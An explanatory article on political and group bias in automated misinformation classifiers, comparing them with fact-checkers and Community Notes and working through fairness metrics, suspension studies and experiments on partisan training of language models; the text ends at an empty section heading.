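# Bias in automated misinformation classifiers, and labelling by crowds or experts instead

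## How content gets labelled false, and who does the labelling

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who posts it. Social media companies have tried for about a decade to find and mark it, but people post far more than any staff could read, so software does much of the work. A misinformation classifier is a program that assigns a truth or credibility label to a post, an article, a claim or a whole outlet. A chatbot also counts as one when someone asks it to judge whether something is true. These programs make mistakes, and critics argue that the mistakes affect some political sides, languages, groups and topics more than others. One response is to have people assign the labels instead, whether ordinary users, volunteers or professional fact-checkers. In practice, software and people are both involved at nearly every step.

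### One post through the pipeline

*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) divides automated detection into three tasks: spotting claims worth checking, retrieving evidence about them, and predicting a verdict. Platforms add a shortcut for claims that somebody has already checked, and they finish by acting on the post. One example of a claim to check, which circulated on Facebook in the 2010s, is that you can save a person having a stroke by pricking their finger with a needle and drawing blood.

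Before fact-checkers can review a post, someone or something has to select it. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) describes how the company did this at the time. Its software gathered signals, including whether the page sharing the post had spread a lot of false news before, whether commenters wrote phrases of disbelief, and whether any user had marked the post as false. A classifier combined these signals, compared the post with past examples, and estimated how likely a fact-checker would be to call it false. This estimate determined whether the post went to the fact-checkers. Antonia Woodford, a product manager at the company, said "there are no clean signals about false news." User reports alone could not trigger a check, because people also report posts they merely dislike.

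Meta, Facebook's parent company, runs a fact-checking programme outside the United States. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company may temporarily show a post lower in people's feeds if it is predicted to be misinformation, before any fact-checker has looked at it.

Software then looks for other posts and links that repeat the debunked claim. Facebook's *Seeing the Truth* (2018) reports that after a French fact-checker debunked the stroke claim, the company's software found more than 20 domains and 1,400 links spreading it. One human judgement therefore covered all of those links, and a mistaken one would have affected just as many. Meta now adds notices automatically only to content that is identical or nearly identical to the checked item. It generally leaves reworded versions alone, because a small change of phrasing can make a false claim true, so a paraphrase of the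 stroke post has to join the queue for its own check.

If no earlier check fits, the post needs a new verdict. In Meta's programme, a person may call sources or authenticate a video before rating the post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Fully automated systems predict the verdict instead. Older ones use a trained classifier, which may draw on the post's writing style, how it spreads, the credibility of its source, or how its content compares with known facts. Newer ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems of this newer kind, which search for documents, use other software tools, reason about what they find and explain their answers in ordinary prose.

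The platform can then label the post, reduce its reach, remove it, or restrict or suspend the account. Meta cuts the reach of posts rated False or Altered the most, and that of Partly False posts less. Accounts that keep sharing False or Altered content temporarily lose recommendations, reach and the ability to earn money. Facebook reported in *Hard Questions* (2018) that a "false" rating reduces a post's future views by more than 80% on average. An accurate post wrongly rated false can therefore lose most of its audience even if it isn't removed.

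### What a trained classifier learns

Developers train a classifier on items that already carry labels, adjusting it until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The labels they treat as correct are called the ground truth. Nothing in this procedure checks the items against the facts. If the labellers were too hard on one kind of post, the classifier learns to be too hard on it as well, and a test against more labels from the same people will score these errors as correct.

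Facebook's classifier was built to predict a fact-checker's opinion. One of its signals was a page's record of false posts, which came from earlier fact-checks. A page that fact-checkers watched closely would build up a longer record than an equally unreliable page they ignored.

Academic classifiers have a similar dependence on old judgements. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) reviewed 248 papers on automated detection. About half of those that worked on single claims relied on just two sources of labels: verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and LIAR, a fixed collection of political statements from 2017. Sources also use different scales. PolitiFact has six grades, from "true" down to "pants on fire", while another common dataset has three, one of which means that the evidence is insufficient. Anyone who wants a program that answers true or false must first decide what to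 do with "half true", and that decision also affects the program's answers.

Source-level labelling gives everything an outlet publishes the same credibility label. It takes less work than article-level labelling, which requires someone to check each article. However, a program trained on source-level labels can score well by recognising the outlet, and it will then label accurate articles from an unreliable outlet as false. Xiao and Mayer found that published methods often detect proxies for misleading content in this way, and that they perform poorly on material unlike their training data.

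### Errors and base rates

A classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer has four possible outcomes. A true positive is misinformation that it flags, and a true negative is accurate content that it leaves alone. A false positive is accurate content that it flags, and a false negative is misinformation that it misses. The number of each kind of error depends on the base rate, the share of content that is misinformation.

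Suppose that 2% of posts are misinformation, that a classifier catches 95% of those, and that it wrongly flags 5% of accurate posts. Over 10,000 posts the counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Accurate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Of the 680 flagged posts, 190 (about 28%) are misinformation. Nearly three out of four flags are wrong, although the classifier is right about 95% of posts overall. In general, if the base rate of misinformation is *b*, and the classifier catches a share *t* of misinformation and wrongly flags a share *f* of accurate content, the proportion of flags that are correct is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is larger than the first, because there is far more accurate content to flag wrongly.

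Accuracy can mislead as the main measure of a classifier when false content is rare. If 2% of posts were false, a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Among the papers in Xiao and Mayer's review that report performance, about 70% claim more than 80% accuracy on at least one task.

How much these errors matter depends on where the classifier sits in the pipeline. The imaginary classifier works fairly well as a filter for human checkers, who would read 680 posts instead of 10,000 and still see 190 of the 200 false ones. If its decisions were final, 490 accurate posts would be penalised.

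If the same classifier, with the same error rates, is used on a second group of users whose posts are 20% misinformation, about 83% of its flags are correct, compared with 28% for the first group. A flagged user in the first group therefore has much better grounds for complaint, even though the classifier wrongly flags accurate posts at the same rate in both groups. Whether that is unfair depends on the measure of fairness.

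### Who labels what now

Labels from people come from four main sources. User-response signals are users' reactions to a post, such as reports, doubting comments and requests for a check. A lay panel is a group of ordinary people who rate the same content so that a researcher or platform can average their ratings. X and Meta's platforms have similar systems called Community Notes, in which users write short corrective notes and rate one another's. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, a selection method called bridging. Expert labellers are professional fact-checkers, subject specialists and trained moderators.

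Platforms have shifted between these sources. Facebook began using outside fact-checkers in December 2016. Twitter, now X, began piloting its notes in January 2021. On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduce its own notes. Testing began that March. Three weeks later, the first notes appeared in public and the American fact-checking programme closed, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

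Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented that change as a return to free expression. It replaced one kind of human label with another. A fact-checker's "false" label reduces a post's reach, whereas a note, according to Meta's *Community Notes*, doesn't affect who can see the post or how widely people can share it. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

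On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but not in Brazil. People in these countries can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes and fact-checkers continue their work. Meta says it will move away from fact-checking there once it is confident that notes work well, but it has set no date. Its Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, had already warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that late and scarce notes might do little about harmful misinformation. The Board took no position then on whether fact-checking should continue, because Meta had not asked. After the September announcement, it urged Meta to keep fact-checking alongside notes, according to the Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

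For the American system, Meta cites 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and 200 million people who saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, notes that this is about 0.036 published notes per contributor, and that the number of sign-ups is a poor guide to who writes the notes. Meta also says that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under fact-checking. These seem to be different posts, since Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on just 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked. In the November 2026 midterms, the first nationwide American vote under the new system, notes appeared on politicians' posts but did not always check a fact, according to Mantzarlis (2026), *Meta's election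 Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*.

On X, people no longer write most of the notes that the public sees. The company opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. Its engineers report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that by June 2026 X's own program, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of displayed notes, meaning notes with enough approval from raters to appear under a post. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) counts six X-run AI writers that dominate the system. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but a model first predicts which posts are likely to earn a displayed note, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. Facebook did something similar in 2018, except that it predicted fact-checkers' verdicts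 rather than volunteers' approval.

Many users skip the notes and ask a chatbot. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests on X between February and September 2025, addressed to either Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, or its rival Perplexity. The bot replies in public, and no human approves the answer. X also treats a user's "is this true?" as a sign that the post may need a note, and passes the post to the AI writers.

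### The case for human labelling

People who want humans to do the labelling are relying on an argument with four premises, even if they seldom set them all out:

1. Classifiers err unevenly across political sides, languages, groups or topics.
2. The unevenness does harm, or costs the labels their legitimacy.
3. Labels from people err less, or more evenly, or in ways that the public finds more acceptable.
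4. People can supply those labels at the speed and cost that a platform needs.

It is hard to show that a classifier flags too many accurate posts from one side, because a researcher needs to know which posts were accurate, and that knowledge normally comes from human labels. If those labels are biased, the measured bias of the classifier will be off by the same amount. A difference in how often two groups get flagged is not enough to show bias either, since one group may post false content more often.

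Neumann and colleagues ask who is harmed by an error. A false positive hurts the person who posted, while a false negative can hurt people whom the post defames or readers who needed accurate information. Errors in selecting which claims to check are the least visible. If the software passes over false claims aimed at a small community, nobody reaches a verdict on them and the mistake goes unrecorded. Labels also need legitimacy, since even a correct one can fail if half of its audience distrusts whoever issued it. Professional fact-checkers have faced this problem, with many conservatives in the United States and elsewhere accusing them of political bias.

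The third premise joins accuracy, evenness and acceptability with "or", but a way of labelling can have one without the others. A panel might be less accurate than a specialist but more widely trusted, so a defender of human labelling has to say which of these the label is for. The premise also compares people with current classifiers, and a finding about a program trained on political statements from 2017 may not apply to a language model that looks up evidence.

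The fourth premise has been a problem for platforms from early on. Facebook's *The Hunt for False News* (2018) listed the ways the company missed misinformation. In one, it spotted a post early and sent it to the fact-checkers, but the post went viral while they did their research. Volunteers cost less, but their attention is limited too. A note on X needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and more than half of the notes still waiting for a decision in June 2026 had fewer than that.

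## When unequal treatment is unfair

There are several ways to compare how a classifier treats two groups, and it can look fair on one and unfair on another. People who accuse a platform of bias usually start with one of these comparisons, that it labelled more posts or suspended more accounts on their side than on the other.

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and 30% of group A's posts are false, compared with 10% of group B's. In both groups, a classifier catches 80% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the accurate ones.

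| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 300 | 100 |
| False posts flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Accurate posts flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 31% | 17% |
| Share of all posts labelled correctly (accuracy) | 87% | 89% |
| Share of accurate posts flagged (false positive rate) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of false posts missed (false negative rate) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 77% | 47% |

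Group A can complain that the classifier flags 31% of its posts but only 17% of group B's. This violates statistical parity, which requires equal flagging rates. Group B can reply that 53% of the flags on its posts are wrong, compared with 23% for group A. That violates predictive parity, which requires equal precision.

The classifier does satisfy a third rule, error rate balance, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Someone who posts an accurate claim has the same 10% risk of being flagged in either group. Accuracy is also nearly equal, but it's a poor test of fairness because it doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. A classifier that wrongly flagged 100 of one group's accurate posts and missed 100 of the other group's false ones would be 90% accurate for both.

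### Why the measures conflict

The 14-point gap in flagging follows from the 20-point gap in base rates. The classifier flags 80% of false posts and 10% of accurate ones, so a false post is 70 points more likely to be flagged, and 70% of 20 points is 14 points. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that a classifier with equal error rates can flag both groups equally often only if their base rates match or the classifier is no better than random.

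A platform could still force the flagging rates to match. If it acted on a random 170 of group A's 310 flags, it would catch only about 132 of that group's 300 false posts, or 44%, while still catching 80% of group B's. Raising group B to 310 flags would be worse, because that group wrote only 100 false posts and at least 210 of the flags would be wrong.

Bargh and colleagues explain that many legal and professional frameworks still use equal flagging rates because counting flags doesn't require ground truth. They recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on the comparison, but for misinformation, that check does require ground truth.

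Equal precision conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The middle term is the number of wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying it by the share of all posts that are correctly flagged, *p*(1 − FNR), gives the wrong flags as a share of all posts. Dividing that by 1 − *p* gives them as a share of the accurate posts.

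If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In the example, if a developer raises group B's precision to 77%, matching group A's, and the classifier still catches 80 of group B's false posts, it can wrongly flag only about 23 of that group's accurate posts. That is a false positive rate of 2.6%. Group A's rate would be nearly four times as high.

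Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the program, answered that its high-risk ratings were about equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, so if the program was equally precise for both groups, at least one kind of error rate had to differ between them.

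*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for systems that give each case a probability. It considered two conditions: a score should mean the same thing in every group, and people with the same true outcome should get the same average score whichever group they belong to. A system can meet both only if it predicts perfectly or the groups' base rates are equal, and it can come close to meeting both only if one of those is nearly true. The proof makes no assumption about who or what produces the scores, so it also applies to human judges. Replacing a classifier with fact-checkers or volunteers may reduce mistakes, but the conflict remains as long as the labellers make some mistakes and the groups' base rates differ.

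Which measure to use depends partly on what the platform does with a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. By the same reasoning, a filter that chooses posts for fact-checkers should miss the same share of each group's false posts, while a system that suspends accounts should suspend the same share of innocent users in each group. Readers who see a label mostly need to know how often such labels are right.

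Even a gap in false positive rates doesn't prove that the software is biased. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also includes a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups with different base rates. Whenever both groups had the same cut-off score, the one with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives. The simulation equalised the false positive rates only by lowering the other group's cut-off, which wrongly flagged more of its members.

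The false positive rate also depends on which accurate posts a researcher counts. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that when a system decides whom to detain, a group's false positive rate falls if the group gains people the system would never have detained, even though the system wrongly detains as many people as before. Similarly, if group B also posted 900 holiday photos and the classifier flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would drop from 10% to 5%, with the same 90 wrong flags.

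### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study in *Nature* that tested whether unequal sanctions are evidence of political bias. Mosleh and four co-authors identified 100,000 Twitter users who, in October 2020, had shared hashtags about the American election. They then randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

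The researchers also examined what these users had shared in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the most-shared mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news outlets. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of leaning left, a politically balanced panel of laypeople also rated the sites. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user.

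This panel had 970 members, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* It gave fairly high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail, as well as The New York Times, so it was not simply hostile to conservative media. Before It's News and Real News Right Now were among the lowest-rated sites. The Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers counted only the ratings of Republican panellists. They found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality sharing in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

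They then simulated a politically neutral policy in which each link to a low-quality site carried a 1% chance of suspension, whoever posted it. The policy would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users, according to the result quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, a blog post that strongly favours the study's conclusion. Lawyers call this disparate impact, where one rule affects a group more heavily, as opposed to disparate treatment, where the rule itself differs between groups. Mosleh and his co-authors argue that the unequal impact is justifiable because platforms have a legitimate interest in reducing misinformation.

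The simulated ratio is well below the real one of 4.4, but the gap doesn't measure Twitter's bias, because the simulated ratio depends on the assumed 1% chance of suspension per link. If one user shares 5 low-quality links and another shares 20, a 1% chance per link gives them about a 5% and an 18% chance of suspension, a ratio of 3.7. A 10% chance per link gives them about 41% and 88%, a ratio of 2.1. The researchers also estimated that the Trump-hashtag accounts were more likely to be bots. Twitter suspended accounts for other reasons too, and nobody outside the company knows why it suspended each account.

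### Notes on Republican and Democratic posts

The *Nature* study used ratings of whole outlets. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts on X and used Community Notes as the labels. These notes need approval from users who normally disagree, so the gap between the parties should disappear if left-leaning fact-checkers created it.

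The researchers collected 218,382 English-language notes that contributors had proposed on 162,228 posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed, and used a language model for unclear cases. About 60% of the proposed notes were on Republicans' posts. Raters approved 10.41% of these and 6.78% of the notes on Democrats' posts. As a result, Republicans' posts received about 70% of the 19,569 approved notes, 2.3 times the Democratic share. With only one of the researchers' two methods of inferring party from followed accounts, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. The Republican share was highest on health, at 82%, and lowest on the economy, at 64%.

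One alternative explanation is that Republicans post more. Renault and colleagues checked this with a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the" and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans. They say this rules out a base rate artefact, but by "base rate" they mean each party's share of all posts, not the share of each party's posts that is false. They were trying to find out that second share, using approved notes as a proxy.

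Another explanation is that Democrats outnumber Republicans among the people who write notes. In that case, requiring cross-party approval should have shrunk the imbalance, but it grew from 60% to 70%. This is good evidence against simple partisan voting by raters, but weaker evidence about how much misinformation each party posts, because a post can get a note only if someone chooses to write one. Notes on Democrats' posts might fail more often because the posts are accurate, or because the notes are worse. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts during the period and raters approved 13, which could mean that a president attracts a lot of frivolous notes.

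The count for each party also depends on who chooses the posts. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that note writers more often pick Republicans' posts, while users who request notes more often pick Democrats'. *Request a Note* (2025) found that Republicans' posts were still more likely to get a note among posts where users had requested one, but describes this result as hard to interpret.

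The approval rule also leaves too much polarizing content without notes, according to *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026), so the approved notes are not a fair sample of misleading content. Agreement across parties may not cover every relevant disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that raters also divide along a second line, largely independent of left and right, which the paper interprets as trust in institutions. If that interpretation is correct, a Republican and a Democrat who both trust health agencies could approve a note that distrustful members of both parties would reject.

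### What the gaps leave open

The two studies make it likely that, among politically active American users in these years, the Republican side posted more misinformation. If so, even a politically neutral system would have sanctioned that side more often. But, as Mosleh accepts, the analysis does not rule out bias by the platforms.

Neither study measured a classifier's error rates. In the example at the start of this section, the software flagged 310 of group A's posts, 240 of them false and 70 accurate. It could also have reached 310 by flagging 180 false posts and 130 accurate ones. Group A's base rate and flagging rate would be the same, but its false positive rate would be 19% instead of 10%, while group B's stayed at 10%. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the classifier's output with labels for individual posts. The *Nature* study had labels only for sources and data on sanctions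 only for accounts, so it couldn't show whether Twitter had punished anyone for an accurate post.

Some critics also reject the labels. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* describes their common objection that the fact-checkers may lean liberal, or the list of fake news sites may lean conservative, and either could produce the gap. It replies that conservatives shared more low-quality material even when Republicans did the rating. This answers the worry about liberal fact-checkers well, but it answers the worry about the list less well, because the Republican panellists could only rate the 60 sites they were given. If unreliable left-wing sites were missing, links to them went uncounted. Panellists may also distrust a site just because they have never heard of it.

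The political scientist Clifford Bob submitted a formal critique of the study to *Nature*, which rejected it. In his list of *unpublished goodies*, he says the critique identifies "major flaws" in the basic premises of research on misinformation control. The researchers warn that their sample doesn't represent conservatives or liberals in general and that the pattern may differ at other times. Reason suggests that election results could matter, since Trump supporters had an obvious motive to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, while Democrats had more reason to share dubious explanations of Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016.

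Similar gaps in sanctions can also have quite different causes. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco et al., 2021) surveyed 909 people about whether a social media site had removed their posts or accounts for reasons they disagreed with. Conservatives reported losing accounts more often than moderates (21% against 10%), and transgender people more often than cisgender people (19% against 10%). The researchers then analysed participants' descriptions of what the sites had removed. Among conservatives, 20% described content that was clearly false. Among transgender participants, 21% described posts that were removed as adult content despite following the site's rules. These are participants' own accounts, and the researchers couldn't check them against the platforms' records. If they are roughly right, comparing removal rates alone would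 have counted correct enforcement and false positives together.

### Who bears the errors and who is believed

These comparisons all group posts by who wrote them, but errors also harm readers and the people whom posts describe. To cover everyone affected, Neumann and colleagues build on informational justice, an idea that the information scientist Kay Mathiesen developed for libraries. They match each role that people can have in relation to a post with a kind of justice.

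People who post have a claim to participatory justice, meaning a fair chance to speak and be heard. The relevant comparison for them is the false positive rate across groups of authors. The people whom posts describe have a claim to recognitional justice, meaning fair and accurate representation. An auditor has to group posts by subject to see whether false negatives affect them unequally. A classifier might treat immigrant and native-born authors identically and still miss more of the false claims about immigrants. Neumann and colleagues mention WhatsApp rumours that led a mob to murder the people named in them.

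Distributive justice here entitles readers to a fair share of reliable information. Leniency towards the people who post can conflict with this. Facebook reportedly responded to complaints of anti-conservative bias by relaxing some of its standards, which left some misinformation from conservative sources unlabelled. Neumann and colleagues point out that such a change harms conservative readers, who are now more likely to see false claims without a warning.

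Fact-checking organisations are also unevenly distributed. According to the cited figures, North America had about 136 per billion people and Asia about 19. A system that looks for existing fact-checks will therefore find less evidence about claims that matter mainly in Asia. Errors can also compound from one stage to the next. For example, the software that selects claims for checking might pick up 80% of the false claims that affect one community and 60% of those that affect another. If the verdict stage then catches the same shares of the false claims it receives, the whole system catches 64% for the first community and 36% for the second.

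Neumann and colleagues add to Mathiesen's account the people who supply evidence, such as users who report a post, raters and fact-checkers. These people have a claim to epistemic justice, which means getting the credibility their knowledge deserves. If a platform checks only what the largest number of users ask about, it will rarely check what a small community reports, however well founded the reports are. Averaging can have a similar effect. When most members of a lay panel know nothing about a subject and two know it well, a majority vote discards what those two know.

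## Uneven errors by political leaning

A classifier can pick up a political bias from its training labels, from its language model's training text, or from cues that happen to accompany falsehood in the training data, such as an outlet's house style. Researchers have tested all three sources of bias, mostly in programs that chatbots have since surpassed. In their audits, they sometimes mistook a difference in base rates for bias, and sometimes missed real errors because the labels were bad. Some of the same problems have appeared in chatbots.

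### One label for a whole outlet

Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms*, trained five kinds of classifier on about 102,000 news articles from 24 outlets. They labelled each article with its outlet's credibility rating from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. The classifiers used features of the writing, such as the length of the headline, the emotional tone, and how often words like "Republican" or "left-wing" appeared, without checking claims against outside sources. The best classifier matched the labels for 87% of left-leaning articles and 88% of right-leaning ones.

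The classifier also called right-leaning articles "real" 0.60 times as often as left-leaning ones, which Park and colleagues treated as bias. The labels it learned from were even more uneven. By the paper's article counts, 71% of left-leaning articles and 39% of right-leaning ones were labelled real under NewsGuard's ratings, a ratio of 0.55. The classifier had mostly learned to repeat these labels, so any bias had to be in them. Two sites, Drudge Report and Instapundit, supplied 87% of the right-leaning articles labelled fake.

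Several of the same researchers then checked articles individually. In *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 articles from the first ten days of February 2018, split equally among reliable left, unreliable left, reliable right and unreliable right outlets. Two doctoral students, one a former professional fact-checker, compared the claims with existing fact-checks, primary sources and coverage in reputable outlets. They dropped articles that were not about American politics, leaned neither way or contained nothing they could verify, which left 706.

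The students rated 516 of these mostly true, 169 a mix of true and false, and 21 mostly false. The researchers counted the mixed articles as false, so nearly nine in ten of their "false" articles contained some accurate reporting, along with a misleading headline or at least one major claim that was exaggerated, speculative, out of context or otherwise misleading.

The researchers could compare this new label with the outlet's rating for 662 of the articles. The two agreed 51% of the time, while labels in these proportions would agree about 48% of the time by chance. Articles from outlets rated unreliable were only slightly more likely to be false or mixed (118 of 368, or 32%) than articles from outlets rated reliable (72 of 294, or 24%).

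There were mistakes in both directions and on both political sides. The checkers passed 64 of 76 articles from Bipartisan Report, a left-leaning site with an unreliable rating. NewsBusters, a right-leaning site that NewsGuard considered reliable, had 32 false or mixed articles out of 79. Eleven of the 12 articles from Drudge Report were mostly true. That is a small sample, but the 2022 study had used 18,884 articles from the site and labelled them all fake, so the audit counted a success whenever the classifier flagged an accurate one.

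The article-level labels also contain errors. Only one student rated each article in the final set. In a trial on 110 articles, the coders' agreement on credibility was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the mismatch with NewsGuard must come from the students' errors.

### What the accuracy gap measures

Park and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the articles they had checked. It correctly classified 81.5% of left-leaning articles and 65.9% of right-leaning ones. They concluded that political bias was obvious, but the paper's counts suggest a more ordinary explanation for the gap.

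| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 395 | 311 | 706 |
| False or mixed | 78 (20%) | 112 (36%) | 190 (27%) |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 81.5% | 65.9% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy of calling every article true | 80.3% | 64.0% | 73.1% |

The classifier's error rates for the two sides differed by 15.6 points. A program that called every article true would have a gap of 16.3 points, because false articles were more common on the right in this sample. A program that seldom flags anything will be wrong more often where false articles are more common.

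The table also shows that the classifier had learned very little. Park and colleagues say that it comfortably beat a baseline of 58.9%, but that figure seems to come from a table that swaps the counts of true and false right-leaning articles. With the counts corrected, the baseline is 71% for the articles in that table and 73% for the full set.

Evidence of discrimination would require separate error rates for accurate and false articles on each side. The paper doesn't give these, but they can be roughly estimated from its other figures. The share of articles that the classifier called credible was about 3 percentage points higher for right-leaning articles than for left-leaning ones, and 1.03 times as large. Both figures can be correct only if the classifier called nearly 90% or more of the articles on each side credible. If the shares were 87% for the left and 90% for the right, the published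 accuracies imply that it caught about 36% of false left-leaning articles and 17% of false right-leaning ones. It would also have wrongly flagged about 7% of accurate left-leaning articles and 6% of accurate right-leaning ones.

Other combinations also fit the rounded figures, but in all of them the program misses most of the false articles on both sides. If the reconstruction is roughly right, conservative writers had no more reason to complain than liberal writers, but conservative readers had more reason than liberal readers, because the program left more of the falsehoods in their news unmarked.

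### Two attempted repairs

The Park studies tested two standard methods of reducing bias. One, reject option classification, changes the classifier's output. When an article's score is near the cutoff, the method gives it the favourable label if it comes from the disadvantaged side, which the researchers took to be the political right, and the unfavourable label if it comes from the other side. Two articles with the same borderline score can get different labels because of their politics, so the method replaces disparate impact with disparate treatment.

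In the 2022 study, the method raised the ratio of "real" labels from 0.60 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 87.9% to 82.7%. Because Park and colleagues measured accuracy against outlet ratings, it is unknown how much accuracy was actually lost. With the article-level labels, the method narrowed the accuracy gap to 9.7 points, but overall accuracy dropped to 70.7%, which is worse than labelling every article true.

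The other method, the disparate impact remover, changes the input. If right-leaning articles tended to have longer headlines, for example, it would adjust the recorded lengths until both sides had a similar distribution, so that headline length no longer indicated an article's politics. Park and colleagues preferred this method because it cut the accuracy gap to 2.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy to 75.2%.

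Together, those two numbers mean that the method lowered accuracy on left-leaning articles from 81.5% to about 76% at best. It improved performance on right-leaning articles by eight points or more, but it also widened the gap between the two sides' shares of "credible" labels, as can happen when fairness measures conflict. Neither repair adds any information about whether an article is true.

### Partisan training text

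Developers first train a language model to predict missing words in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it on labelled examples. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether political slant in pretraining affects the verdicts the model gives after the second stage.

Researchers made four copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and gave each one extra pretraining on different text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They then trained and tested every copy on the same 29,556 items, labelled true or fake. Since everything else was the same, any consistent difference between the copies had to come from the extra text.

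The copies performed about equally well overall. Their balanced accuracy, which gives true and fake items equal weight, ranged from 86.0% to 88.6%, with the right-leaning copies slightly behind. Unmodified RoBERTa reached 88.8%. But the left-leaning copies caught more misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more from outlets such as CNN and The New York Times, while the right-leaning copies did the opposite.

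The same pattern appears with two claims that the dataset labels fake. Donald Trump said in 2016 that crime was reaching record levels, and Bernie Sanders said that people in Flint paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. Both left-leaning copies flagged Trump's claim and passed Sanders's, and both right-leaning copies did the reverse.

The experiment is good evidence that the training text caused the differences, because nothing else changed, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Some results for single outlets seem to rest on very few items. The left-news copy's 82.35% on The Washington Times matches 14 correct answers out of 17, and its 96.30% on National Review matches 26 out of 27. Feng and colleagues also deliberately chose one-sided training text, whereas the developers of general-purpose models mix text from many sources.

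Feng and colleagues' main fix was to combine the verdicts of differently slanted copies of the model. This partisan ensemble reached a balanced accuracy of 90.9%, against 88.6% for the best single copy, apparently because each copy caught some of what the others missed. The ensemble resembles the politically balanced panel that rated news sites in the study of Twitter suspensions. It takes more computing than a single model, and Feng and colleagues accept that people may have to settle the disagreements. They also suggest choosing the slant to suit the task, since right-leaning text makes a model better at finding errors in The New York Times, though a platform that did this would be deciding which side to examine more closely.

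### Learning the outlet instead of the falsehood

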